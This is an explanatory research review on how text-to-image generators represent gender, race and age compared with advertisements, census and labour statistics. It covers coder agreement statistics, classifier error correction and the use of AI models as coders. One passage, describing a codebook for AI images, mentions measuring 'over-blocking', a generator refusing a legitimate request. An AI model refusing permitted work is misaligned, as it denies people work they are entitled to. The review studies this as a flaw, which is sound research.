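Much of the difference between these studies' results comes from the wording of the prompts. Across several studies, DALL-E 3's share of women was 48% for a portrait of "a person", 28% for "a competent person", 25% for PittAd's advertising messages, and 14% in OpenAI's own test, which used prompts such as "a doctor". SDXL's results vary more. It drew women in 88% of its portraits of "a person", but Gupta and Brown found that when prompts named occupations, it leaned further towards men than the versions of Stable Diffusion before and after it. Neither model has a single gender default that a researcher could compare with the advertising record.

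This matters for advertising because an ad's message often implies competence or work. "I should use this bank because it will manage my money well" is closer to "a competent person" than to "a person". This may explain why PittAd's messages produced so many men, though nobody has tested it.

The number of people in each picture probably explains part of the difference in the race results. Portraits come out overwhelmingly white. People of colour were nearly absent from Weinmann and colleagues' pictures, and Balestri found that 96% of faces were white. Aghazadeh and Kovashka found only 43% to 70% using the same DeepFace software as Balestri, so the software can't be the whole reason for their lower figures. Advertisements often show groups, and generators add variety to groups. Entezami and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 gave most of their groups a mixture of skin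 tones. If a generator put three non-white friends around one white person, the white share would be 25%, even if all its portraits showed white people.

Human selection probably explains why fashion campaigns look better than the Facebook group. Fashion brands have staff who discard pictures that might embarrass the company, while members of the group post whatever they like looking at. In both cases the published pictures reflect the generator's default and somebody's taste, and the two can't be separated without the discarded pictures. Studies that started from their own prompts measure defaults more cleanly, but their pictures may never have reached an audience.

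Finally, the researchers used different baselines. Weinmann and colleagues tested against an even split of men and women, while the image-bank study compared AI pictures with photographs that already overrepresented women. PittAd's advertisements overrepresented men. A generator whose pictures showed 50% women would count as unbiased in the first study, as showing fewer women than the usual commercial picture in the second, and as showing more women than the usual advertisement by PittAd's figures.

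### Newer generators

Researchers have directly compared only superseded models with advertisements. DALL-E 3 came out in 2023, and Aghazadeh and Kovashka used versions of Flux and AuraFlow from 2024. Weinmann and colleagues' three generators are as old or nearly as old. No published study seems to have compared GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 or any other generator released in 2026 with a collection of real advertisements.

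Research on newer models has used other kinds of prompts. In Entezami and colleagues' pictures for software engineering courses, Imagen 4 drew more men than women even in groups, though the imbalance was much smaller than in its pictures of one person. GPT Image 2 did not draw more men than women in groups. These results may not apply to advertising scenes, such as a family eating breakfast cereal.

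Balestri's tests of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 used only prompts such as "a person", but they allow a rough comparison on age. The people in Google's pictures looked 26.5 years old on average and those in OpenAI's 31.7, and children and old people hardly appeared. In the 2025 Cannes ads, 9.7% of characters were 60 or over, which suggests that the two generators skewed more toward young adults than award-winning advertising does. The image-bank study also found younger people in the AI pictures, so the separate studies agree on age.

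Newer generators are not necessarily closer to the advertising record or to any other baseline. Gupta and Brown found no steady improvement over four generations of Stable Diffusion, and SDXL was more skewed than its predecessor. In a preliminary comparison, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed less bias in four of five occupations, but that model too has since been replaced.

Repeating the generator side of the PittAd comparison would be easy because Aghazadeh and Kovashka have published their code. A researcher could send the same messages to a current generator and count again, preferably with enough people in each topic to draw a firm conclusion about cars. Updating the advertising side would be harder. Comparing a 2026 generator with advertisements from 2017 or earlier would mix changes in the technology with changes in casting, and separating the two would require a new collection of advertisements.

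## Does coding reliability carry over to generated images?

A new comparison of generated images with real advertisements would still require coders to be equally consistent on both. Otherwise, part of the difference could come from the coding. Researchers have measured consistency on both kinds of picture, but with different codebooks and statistics, so the published figures are hard to compare.

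### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two coders put in the same category. It flatters coders when one category is very common, because two people who labelled at random would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned categories at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

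Suppose two coders classify 100 faces by gender and agree on 90. If each marks half the faces as women, they would agree by chance on half the faces (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50), so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. If they then code race and again agree on 90 faces, but each marks 90% of the faces as white, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

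The lower figure reflects a real problem. In the second case, the coders agree that 85 faces are white and five are not, and they split on the other ten. They therefore agree on only five of the 15 faces that at least one coder marked as not white, and those 15 matter most to a researcher measuring how often a generator shows people who aren't white.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the other side:

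alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is usually close to kappa when there are two coders, but it also works with any number of coders and with missing judgments. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used it because two or three people had checked each of an AI model's answers about pictures. Their judgments matched 98.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.86.

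Gwet's AC1, a newer coefficient, uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one category comes to dominate. The table shows how much the statistics differ when coders agree on 90 of 100 faces.

| | Each coder marks 50% as women | Each coder marks 90% as white |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

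Researchers often judge kappa by a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. On either scale, the coders in the last column pass or fail depending on which statistic the researcher chose.

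Generators often produce lopsided output. In Balestri's test, about 96% of the faces looked white. If two coders each marked four faces in every 100 as not white but never chose the same ones, they would still agree on 92% of the faces, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. Suppose two coders label 100 portraits, agree that 96 show white people and two don't, and disagree on the other two. Kappa is 0.66. If one coder changes one label to match the other's, kappa can rise to 0.85. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compared people and language models as coders of text, warns of the same effect in samples of 100. A larger sample makes kappa more stable but doesn't raise it. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models coded 62,096 texts and agreed on 97% of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because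 the category being coded covered about 5% of the texts.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing the coders on a balanced set of images, generated with prompts that name each group, and reporting agreement separately for each category. This measures how well the coders can tell the groups apart, regardless of the generator's default.

### Advertisements beside generated portraits

Two students coded all 2,861 characters in Roßner and Eisend's German study, so there is an agreement figure for every variable. Two of the studies of generated images also published agreement figures. In Weinmann and colleagues' study, the first author sorted the portraits into women and men, and the second author independently sorted 20% of them. Mucher and colleagues had two team members label each person's race in 300 randomly chosen portraits, then compared both sets of labels with those of Gemini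 2.5 Flash, the Google model that had coded the whole collection.

| Variable | Real advertisements | Generated portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97%, kappa 0.95 | 100% agreement |
| Ethnicity or race | 84%, kappa 0.67 | kappa 0.786 between two people; 0.715 on average between people and Gemini |
| Hispanic only | no separate figure | Fleiss' kappa 0.463 |
| Setting | 71%, kappa 0.63 | not coded |
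| Occupation | 77%, kappa 0.62 | not coded |
| Interaction between ethnic groups | 73%, kappa 0.60 | not coded |
| Product value | 77%, kappa 0.62 | not coded |
| Product type | 91%, kappa 0.82 | not coded |

The reliability of gender coding seems to carry over well. Weinmann's team coded about 115 portraits twice without disagreement. With a sample that size, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, almost exactly the rate in the German advertisements. The portraits were also an easy test, since nearly all showed one person and the coders had only two categories.

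For race, the two people labelling generated portraits agreed more than the two students labelling advertisements. But Mucher's team asked for pictures like ID photos, whereas a character in a commercial may be small, half turned away or on screen for two seconds. The German codebook also had six ethnic categories that match people's appearance to differing degrees. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that generated people are easier to classify in advertising scenes.

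The Hispanic category was the hardest to code reliably. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was only 0.463, moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. When the coders disagreed over whether a face was Hispanic, the alternative was white 59% of the time and Asian 33%. Gemini tended to choose Hispanic for faces that the human coders considered white. This uncertainty would affect any comparison of Latino representation between generators and advertisements.

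In the German data, the students disagreed on the ethnic minority code for 14% of the characters, and a third coder made the final decision. Minorities made up 31.3% of the characters in the resulting baseline, compared with 27.2% of the population. With a gap of only about four points, the third coder's decisions could have determined whether minorities came out as overrepresented or underrepresented.

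Interaction, occupation, product value and setting had the lowest kappas in the advertisements, and neither portrait study coded any of them. Occupation had higher raw agreement than setting but a slightly lower kappa, because both students put so many characters under "other" or "unknown" that they would often have matched by chance. Occupation might be easier to code in generated pictures when the prompt names a job. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, for example, the generated nurses have stethoscopes and the sheriffs have badges. An advertising brief for a breakfast cereal gives no such cue, and nobody seems to have published agreement figures for such scenes.

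### When everybody smiles

Perfect agreement between coders is useless if the category never varies. Weinmann and colleagues planned to code every portrait of a man or a woman as smiling or not smiling, and then to compare the two genders. Of the 770 faces, 509 (66%) smiled, and almost all of the variation was between generators. All 258 of DALL-E 3's people smiled, as did 249 of Stable Diffusion XL's 256, but only two of Midjourney's 256 did.

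Men and women smiled almost equally often within each generator, so the code could not distinguish them. Two coders would presumably have agreed on every DALL-E 3 face, but kappa would have been undefined because chance agreement would also have been 100%.

The team replaced the code with a measure of how broad each smile was. They marked the corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, which form a flat triangle, and averaged the angles at the two corners. These angles grow as the corners of the mouth rise. Among the smiling faces, the average was 16.6 degrees for women and 14.0 for men. The team excluded Midjourney from this analysis because it had produced almost no smiles.

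Measuring the angle of the mouth instead of counting smiles makes generated images harder to compare with advertising, because counts of smiling people in old advertisements can't be converted into degrees. Somebody would have to measure the mouths in those advertisements too. But the angle may be closer to what Goffman noticed, that women in advertisements smile more broadly than the men beside them.

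Weinmann's measure of facial prominence has a similar problem. The software divided the area of the face by the area of the picture, while the traditional measure divides the height of the face by the height of the visible part of the person. On 30 portraits measured by hand, the two methods correlated at 0.87, so they mostly rank pictures in the same order, but their values are on different scales. Head tilt transferred better, with a correlation of 0.99 between the software's angles and the hand measurements. But the software couldn't locate the face properly in 28 of Midjourney's pictures until the researchers adjusted them.

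### Agreement about a face that belongs to nobody

Reliability is whether coders give the same answer, and validity is whether that answer measures what the researcher wants to know. The distinction is sharper for generated people than for actors, because even when two coders agree completely that a generated face is Hispanic, there is no person whose family history could confirm it. Mucher and colleagues write that racial classification has "no possible ground truth", especially for artificial images.

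Coders of both advertisements and generated images record perceived traits, so the choice of coders matters. Mucher's two coders both belonged to the research team, so their agreement is weak evidence of how viewers in Mexico City would label the same portraits.

Researchers have two substitutes for the missing ground truth. The more common one is the prompt. If they requested "a group of three Black women", they treat every face in the picture as a Black woman's and count how often a coder agrees. This is easy to do on a large scale, but it confuses generator errors with coder errors. If the generator ignored the prompt, a coder who describes the face accurately is marked wrong. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* describes this problem with age, because the faces that its eight generators drew for teenagers and for young adults were often impossible to tell apart.

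Faces generated from prompts that name a demographic group may also be easier to code than the faces in a study of defaults. A generator told to draw a Black woman probably makes the signs of race fairly obvious, while one told only to draw "a person" could produce someone more ambiguous.

The other substitute is a panel of people. In the same study's second test, 19 people recruited through personal contacts each viewed 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six groups named in the prompts. They recognised 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian ones and 89% of the white ones. They did much worse on the other three groups, labelling Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern and dividing Latino faces almost evenly between Latino and Middle Eastern.

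The researchers concluded that nobody could reliably separate these three groups by sight and merged them into one category, "Others". Merging them makes the coding more reliable, but the merged category can't be compared with the advertising figures for any one of the groups. A generator study that did the same couldn't show whether the generator repeated the shortage of Latino characters in the most-watched YouTube advertisements. Coders of real advertisements may also have more cues than a cropped face, such as the language, the clothes and the rest of the family.

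### Software trained on photographs

Programs that classify faces learned mostly from photographs of real people. Generated faces have smoother skin, more regular features and sometimes odd lighting, so a program's accuracy on photographs may not hold for them. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested this using several collections of photographs and 40,000 generated faces whose prompts specified gender, race and age. The table gives the results for DeepFace, which the PittAd comparison used, and FairFace, which was trained on a racially balanced collection.

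| Share of faces classified correctly | DeepFace, photographs | DeepFace, generated | FairFace, photographs | FairFace, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 81.5% | 81.3% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Race, four groups | 79.7% | 80.2% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Race, five groups | 70.0% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Age, five bands | 55.3% | 37.3% | 73.2% | 70.7% |

Overall accuracy on gender and on four racial groups barely changed between photographs and generated faces, so testing on photographs is less of a concern for those categories than one might expect. It is a larger concern for age, where DeepFace put only 37% of generated faces in the right band. The choice of program made a bigger difference than the kind of picture, at least for gender, though a third program, InsightFace, fell from 86.7% gender accuracy on photographs to 77.5% on generated faces.

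Each program's accuracy varies with the images it classifies. DeepFace classified gender correctly for 92.7% of the 1,832 generated faces in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, well above the 81.3% in the table. On race in that test, FairFace was correct for 95.7% of faces, CLIP (a model that matches pictures to written descriptions) for 95.3%, and DeepFace for 87.7%. On the portraits in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), FairFace was correct for 92.8%, DeepFace for 88.4%, and CLIP for only 84.8%.

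The three programs agreed closely on the 1,832 faces, with an alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the test used only four racial groups and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, the groups that people find hardest to distinguish. Programs can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Some coding errors depend on a face's expression or on whether the picture is in colour. FairFace recognised 80% of the white faces that generators had drawn looking disgusted, but only 70% of those drawn looking happy. People in advertisements smile a lot, so a program checked on neutral portraits might undercount white people in them. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared DeepFace with human labels on generated faces and found that the program had trouble with race in greyscale pictures, which matters for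 anyone coding old newspaper advertisements. It also found that DeepFace underestimated ages, especially men's, so the average ages in Balestri's study, which used the same program, may be somewhat too low.

Face detectors can also miss covered faces in generated pictures. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the detector failed on up to 29% of one generator's frightened faces, largely because generators tend to draw frightened people with their hands over their faces.

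### Correcting a measured share

Researchers can correct for a classifier's errors if they know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people in a group whom the classifier puts in that group, and specificity is the share of people outside the group whom it keeps out.

Suppose 40% of the people in a set of generated pictures are women, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% for women. It finds 95% of the women, which is 38% of all the people. It also labels 10% of the men as women, which adds another 6%. The measured share is therefore 44%. To undo the error:

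true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 40%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical testing in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI models that grade other models' answers. They also show that small shares come out too high and large ones too low. The share at which the error changes direction depends on the two error rates, and is about 67% in this example.

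Coding errors distort representation ratios most for rare groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people in the advertisements and 2% of those in the generated images, a ratio of 0.2. The same software would report 18.5% and 11.7%, a ratio of 0.63. A severe shortfall would look fairly mild, even though the researcher had treated both sets identically.

Percentage-point gaps are more robust to coding errors. If the error rates are the same for both sets, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it is smaller but has the same direction. In this example, the true gap of 8 points would be measured as 6.8.

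In their PittAd comparison, Aghazadeh and Kovashka classified gender with DeepFace, which they call imperfect but highly accurate. Their main text gives no error rates. They measured 64% men in the real advertisements and 75% in DALL-E 3's. If DeepFace was as accurate on both sets as it was in the two tests on generated faces (81.3% and 92.7%), the true gap would be about 13 to 18 points instead of 11.

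The shares are much less certain than the gap. At the lower accuracy of 81.3%, the 64% corresponds to about 72% men if DeepFace mistakes men for women as often as women for men. If it only mistakes women for men, the 64% corresponds to about 43% men, and the baseline would have had a female majority. Somebody would have to label a sample of the advertisements by hand and count each kind of mistake to decide between these.

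The measured gap between advertisements and generated pictures is reliable only if the software's error rates are the same on both. Suppose both sets contain 40% women, but the software correctly labels 98% of the men in advertisements and 90% of the men in generated pictures. It would report 39% women in the advertisements and 44% in the generated pictures, even though the true shares are equal. Similar overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the software could mostly mislabel men in one set and women in the other.

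Researchers therefore need separate calibration sets, samples that people have also labelled, for the advertisements and for each generator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration set across models that the judge handles differently, and finds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity are low. The mix of people in the calibration set matters less. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when women make up half the calibration faces but only a tenth of the generated ones, provided the software's error rate for each gender is the same in both sets.

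Correcting a share also widens its margin of error, because the error rates are themselves estimates. With 1,000 generated pictures and a calibration set of 100 women and 100 men, the corrected 40% in the example would have a margin of about six points either way, while the uncorrected 44% would have a misleadingly narrow margin of three. Generating more pictures would only reduce the six points to between four and five. To narrow the margin further, the researcher would have to label more faces by hand. Labeling more men would help most, because the uncertainty about how often the software mislabels men contributes more to the margin.

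This approach assumes that the human labels are correct, which is reasonable for gender in clear portraits. But the human coders disagreed with each other on the Hispanic category, so there the formula would only move the software's result towards one team's opinion.

### A codebook for AI images

Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026), in *Characteristics of AI-generated Images*, offer a four-part codebook for generated pictures in news, education, advertising and similar uses. Over-blocking records whether the generator refused a legitimate request. Flaws covers visual errors, such as distorted bodies, and mistakes in any text in the image. The other two parts, representational and presentational bias, correspond roughly to representation and portrayal.

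Two trained coders tested it on 60 of the 600 outputs that 15 generators produced for an educational brochure about menstruation. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was as follows.

| Variable | Categories | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-blocking | image; refusal | 1.00 |
| Visual errors | no; yes | 0.86 |
| Text errors | no; yes | 0.96 |
| Gender | female; male; non-binary or gender-diverse; not codable | 0.88 |
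| Age | child; adolescent; adult; older adult; not codable | 0.88 |
| Skin tone | lighter; medium; darker; not codable | 0.87 |
| Body type | slim; mid-size; plus-size; not codable | 0.90 |
| Sexualised appearance (women) | no; yes | 0.93 |
| Smiling (women) | no; yes | 0.86 |
| Long hair (women) | no; yes | 0.96 |
| Dress or skirt (women) | no; yes | 1.00 |

These figures are high, but they aren't comparable to the German kappas. AC1 rises when one category dominates, and pictures about menstruation presumably show mostly women. The 0.87 for skin tone might correspond to a much lower kappa, as in the earlier example where the same labels gave 0.88 on one measure and 0.44 on the other. Some codes also apply only to pictures that include a woman, so the coders may have tested them on far fewer than 60 cases.

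The first two parts have no equivalent in advertising codebooks, because published advertisements don't show models with flaws such as a third arm. Recording these flaws lets a researcher check whether coders disagree mainly about badly drawn people.

For a comparison with advertisements, the codebook would need codes for setting, occupation and product, which could come from the German study. Its three bands of skin tone spare coders from deciding who looks Hispanic, but they make comparison with older counts of ethnic groups harder. Its codes for stereotyped presentation apply only to women, so on their own they can't show whether women smile more often than men. Smiling is also still coded yes or no, which would fail on DALL-E 3's portraits in the same way as Weinmann's code. Döring and colleagues invite researchers to expand the list, and they allow coders to number everyone in a picture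 and code each person separately, which suits group scenes.

### AI models as coders

Models that answer questions about pictures now do some of this coding. Mucher's result is one of the few that compares such a model with two people on generated faces. Gemini agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.715 against 0.786). With 300 pictures, either figure could be off by roughly 0.06, so the difference may be small. Comparing the model's agreement with the agreement between people is a better test than a fixed threshold, because even careful people may fall short of the threshold on a hard category.

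Tests on advertising material have measured other things. In *DiffAuction* (2026), ten trained people scored 1,000 generated advertising images on four aspects of how well the images worked as advertisements. A two-step method, in which one AI model described the visual evidence and a second scored it, matched the people's scores better than a model that scored the images directly. Separating description from judgment could also help with codes like function ranking. A model could first describe who is holding what and who is looking at whom, and a researcher could check that description before anyone decides who is in charge.

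*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared several models with people on brand safety, the task of judging whether content is suitable for ads to appear beside. The models scored between 0.87 and 0.91, and the people scored 0.98. The models in both studies have since been superseded, so current ones may do better. The people cost $974, while most of the models cost between $25 and $56. At those prices, a researcher could have a model code everything and spend the savings on people to label the calibration sets.

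A model may not code pictures from different companies equally well. Gemini labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's own Imagen 4 Fast. If Gemini and Imagen learned from similar pictures and captions, Gemini may label Imagen's faces more accurately than its competitors' faces, or have the same blind spots as Imagen. Either would distort a ranking. In Mucher's results, Flux and Imagen were 0.310 and 0.312 from the census figures, so a very small difference in coding errors could have reversed their order.

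Studies of text have found ways to limit this risk. *Same question, different history* used coders from two developers and never let a model judge its own output. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) used six AI coders, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and recalculated its results three times, leaving out one company's coders each time. The differences between companies remained. An image study could do the same and also report, separately for each generator, how well the AI coders agreed with people.

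Choosing which codes to trust still takes a trial with real coders. *Conduct Under Pressure* asked three models that had done none of the coding to predict which of its 17 codes two readers would agree on most. Their ranking correlated at only 0.29 with the average of three human coders' results. The three people's patterns of agreement weren't much more consistent, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.65, so a code that worked for one pair of coders may not work for the next.

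## How much does the verdict depend on the baseline?

Even if coders agreed on every face, the verdict on a generator would depend on what the researcher compares it with. The pictures that Aghazadeh and Kovashka generated from PittAd's advertising messages are a good test case. About 41% of the people in Flux's pictures were women, compared with 25% in DALL-E 3's.

The table divides these shares by four baselines: the 36% women in PittAd's real advertisements, the Geena Davis Institute's figures for Cannes Lions films in 2025 (41.5%) and 2006 (33.9%), and an even split between men and women.

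| Pictures | Women | Ratio to PittAd | Ratio to Cannes 2025 | Ratio to Cannes 2006 | Ratio to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 41% | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| AuraFlow, expanded prompts | 38% | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.76 |
| DALL-E 3 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| AuraFlow | 16% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| PittAd's real advertisements | 36% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Flux overrepresents women compared with PittAd or the 2006 films, matches the 2025 films almost exactly, and underrepresents women compared with parity. DALL-E 3 underrepresents women compared with all four baselines, so the choice of baseline only changes by how much. As the bottom row shows, a generator that copied PittAd's gender balance perfectly would score 1.00 against PittAd and 0.72 against parity.

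These ratios illustrate the logic but aren't reliable measurements, because DeepFace labelled the faces in PittAd's still images, while the Cannes coders counted prominent characters in films.

Mixing coders in this way can badly distort a ratio. If DeepFace was right 81.3% of the time and confused men and women equally often, correcting its labels would raise Flux's ratio to PittAd to 1.29 and lower its ratio to the 2025 films from 0.99 to 0.85. If it only mistook women for men, the corrected ratios would be 1.14 and 1.57. The ratio to PittAd stays above 1 in both cases because the same software labelled both sets, although the five-point gap could still be chance. The ratio to the films could be well below or well above 1, depending on which errors DeepFace made.

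### Passing and failing

A ratio becomes a pass or a fail only when someone decides how much deviation to accept. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls this threshold fairness, and contrasts it with target fairness, which means choosing an ideal and measuring the distance to it. The survey found that most of the literature measures this distance but doesn't set a threshold.

With a tolerance of five percentage points, Flux passes against the 2025 films and just passes against PittAd, where the gap is 4.9 points. It fails against the 2006 films because it shows too many women, and against parity because it shows too few. With a tolerance of ten points, Flux passes all four tests, and even DALL-E 3 passes one, since its share of women is 8.9 points below that of the 2006 films.

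Some baselines are impossible to satisfy together. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which tests AI models on 19 American economic, social and health statistics, includes a mathematical proof that factual accuracy and equal representation trade off against each other. The share in the 2006 films is 16.1 points from parity, so any generator is at least eight points from one of the two baselines and would fail at least one test with a tolerance of five points.

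### Labour statistics and image search

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) made an early comparison of one set of generated pictures with two outside baselines, American labour statistics for 2022 and an earlier study's count of Google image results from 2020. They tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, keeping 50 pictures with people in them for each occupation. Three paid workers labelled each picture, and the majority label counted.

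The share of women in the generated images was within five percentage points of the labour figure in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers. Yet the correlation between the generated shares and the labour figures was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. The generators put occupations in roughly the right order, from mostly male to mostly female, but got most of the percentages wrong.

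Eight out of 43 is a poor score, but even a generator that matched the labour market perfectly would probably have scored only 25 to 30, depending on the mix of occupations. With 50 pictures, such a generator would land within five points only about half the time for an occupation with 50% women, and about three quarters of the time for one with 10%.

Naik and Nushi concluded that the generators were a step back even from image search, which is itself a lenient baseline. Research they cite from 2015 found that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its image results, so a generator that matched image search would still slightly underrepresent women.

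Image search has the advantage of covering subjects that no statistics office counts. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares 8,000 Google images with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 on 160 topics, including emotions, family life and everyday actions. For example, no labour statistic covers "a person eating watermelon", for which Flux-1 drew only white women.

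Later audits used more pictures and more than one wording per occupation. Gupta and Brown, for example, compared pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with both labour statistics and an even split. The two comparisons often give different results. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 55% women for "teacher", which is close to parity but 19 percentage points below women's share of teaching jobs.

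Women hold 9% of pilot jobs in the American figures. The three older versions drew between 12% and 20% women, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 2%. Gupta and Brown call this a regression, and it clearly is one against parity, because the gap grew from 30–38 points to 48. Against the workforce, the older versions overrepresented women by 3 to 11 points and the newer one underrepresents them by 7, so it's hard to say which is further off.

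The baseline also affects which version looks best overall.

| Version | Men, all pictures | Average distance from parity, by occupation | Average gap in women's share against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

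Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is clearly the best of the four versions when measured against the workforce, but by distance from parity it does no better than the oldest. This is because it drew mostly women in seven of the ten occupations that the study classed as historically female, while the earlier versions did so in two to four. That change brought it closer to the labour statistics, but distance from parity is the same whether an occupation is shown as 60% men or 60% women.

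The last column also needs care because the 20 occupations average almost exactly 50% women in the labour figures. The average gap against the workforce therefore nearly equals the gap between women's overall share and 50%. The workforce baseline adds information mainly for individual occupations.

The country may matter as well. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, ran English and German prompts for 151 occupations on five generators and compared the results with German employment figures for 2024. They found no exaggeration of the gender imbalances in the German workforce. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five generators drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce has. But Contreras found that 13 commercial models exaggerated real imbalances, drawing men in 93.0% of pictures for stereotypically male occupations and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. The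 difference could come from the country, the generators, the prompts or the width of the categories. Klassert and colleagues had to match their occupations to broad sectors, and a generator can get a sector's average right while getting most of the jobs in it wrong.

The same German study also measured distance from parity, and all five generators did worse than its benchmark for random variation. DALL-E 3 came closest, with an average of 0.195, or about 20 points from an even split. But the study used only four pictures per prompt, so a perfectly balanced generator would often draw three men and one woman. If the score was an average over single prompts, such a generator would get about 0.19 by chance. DALL-E 3's distance from parity may therefore be mostly noise, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score of 0.381 is too large to be mostly noise.

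### Census figures

Mucher and colleagues wanted a baseline for race that would vary with the prompt. They borrowed the idea from American discrimination law, where a person's name or neighbourhood can stand in for race as evidence. Each prompt described a person who works in a given occupation, a person from a given place, or a person with a given surname. They chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, taking those most strongly represented in each racial group. The three generators each made 100 pictures per prompt, for a total of 45,000.

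Gemini classified the faces as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other, but was less reliable for Hispanic faces. The team compared the results for each prompt with Census Bureau data for that occupation, place or surname. The table gives the average total variation distance between the two.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
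| Place | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surname | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

For the two better generators, about 31 pictures in 100 would have to change category to match the census. Chance explains perhaps five to seven of those, given 100 pictures per prompt. The prompts are deliberately extreme, though, and everyday prompts would probably give different distances.

All three generators consistently showed a smaller share of Black people than the census did. The shortfall was largest in Imagen, where Gemini classified only 172 of roughly 15,000 faces as Black. Imagen fell short for every surname and place where the census share of Black people was above 5%, and by the most where it was above 40%. It drew far too many white people when asked for a person from Baltimore. Stable Diffusion underrepresented white people, while the other two generators overrepresented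 them.

The generators did much better on prompts strongly linked to one national origin. For surnames such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every generator was within 0.1 of the census. The pictures of software developers were also fairly accurate, since they showed few Black or Hispanic people and few work in that job. They would fail if the baseline were equal shares for each group.

Stable Diffusion's racial shares are the furthest from the American census, but it is not the worst by every measure. It drew many Asian people, including as chief executives and actors, and Mucher and colleagues point out that this is closer to the world's population than to America's. It also had the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, its Black faces averaged 31.5, compared with 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen.

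A census baseline requires choosing a country, and the choice can reverse the result. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) lists target shares from several national censuses, each in that country's own categories. The table compares the targets for three of these countries with Flux's advertising pictures from the PittAd comparison, in which DeepFace labelled 56% of the people white and 10% Black.

| Census | White | Flux's ratio | Black | Flux's ratio |
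|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | 43.5% | 1.29 | 10.2% | 0.98 |
| England and Wales, 2021 | 81.7% | 0.69 | 4.0% | 2.48 |
| South Africa, 2022 | 7.3% | 7.7 | 81.7% | 0.12 |

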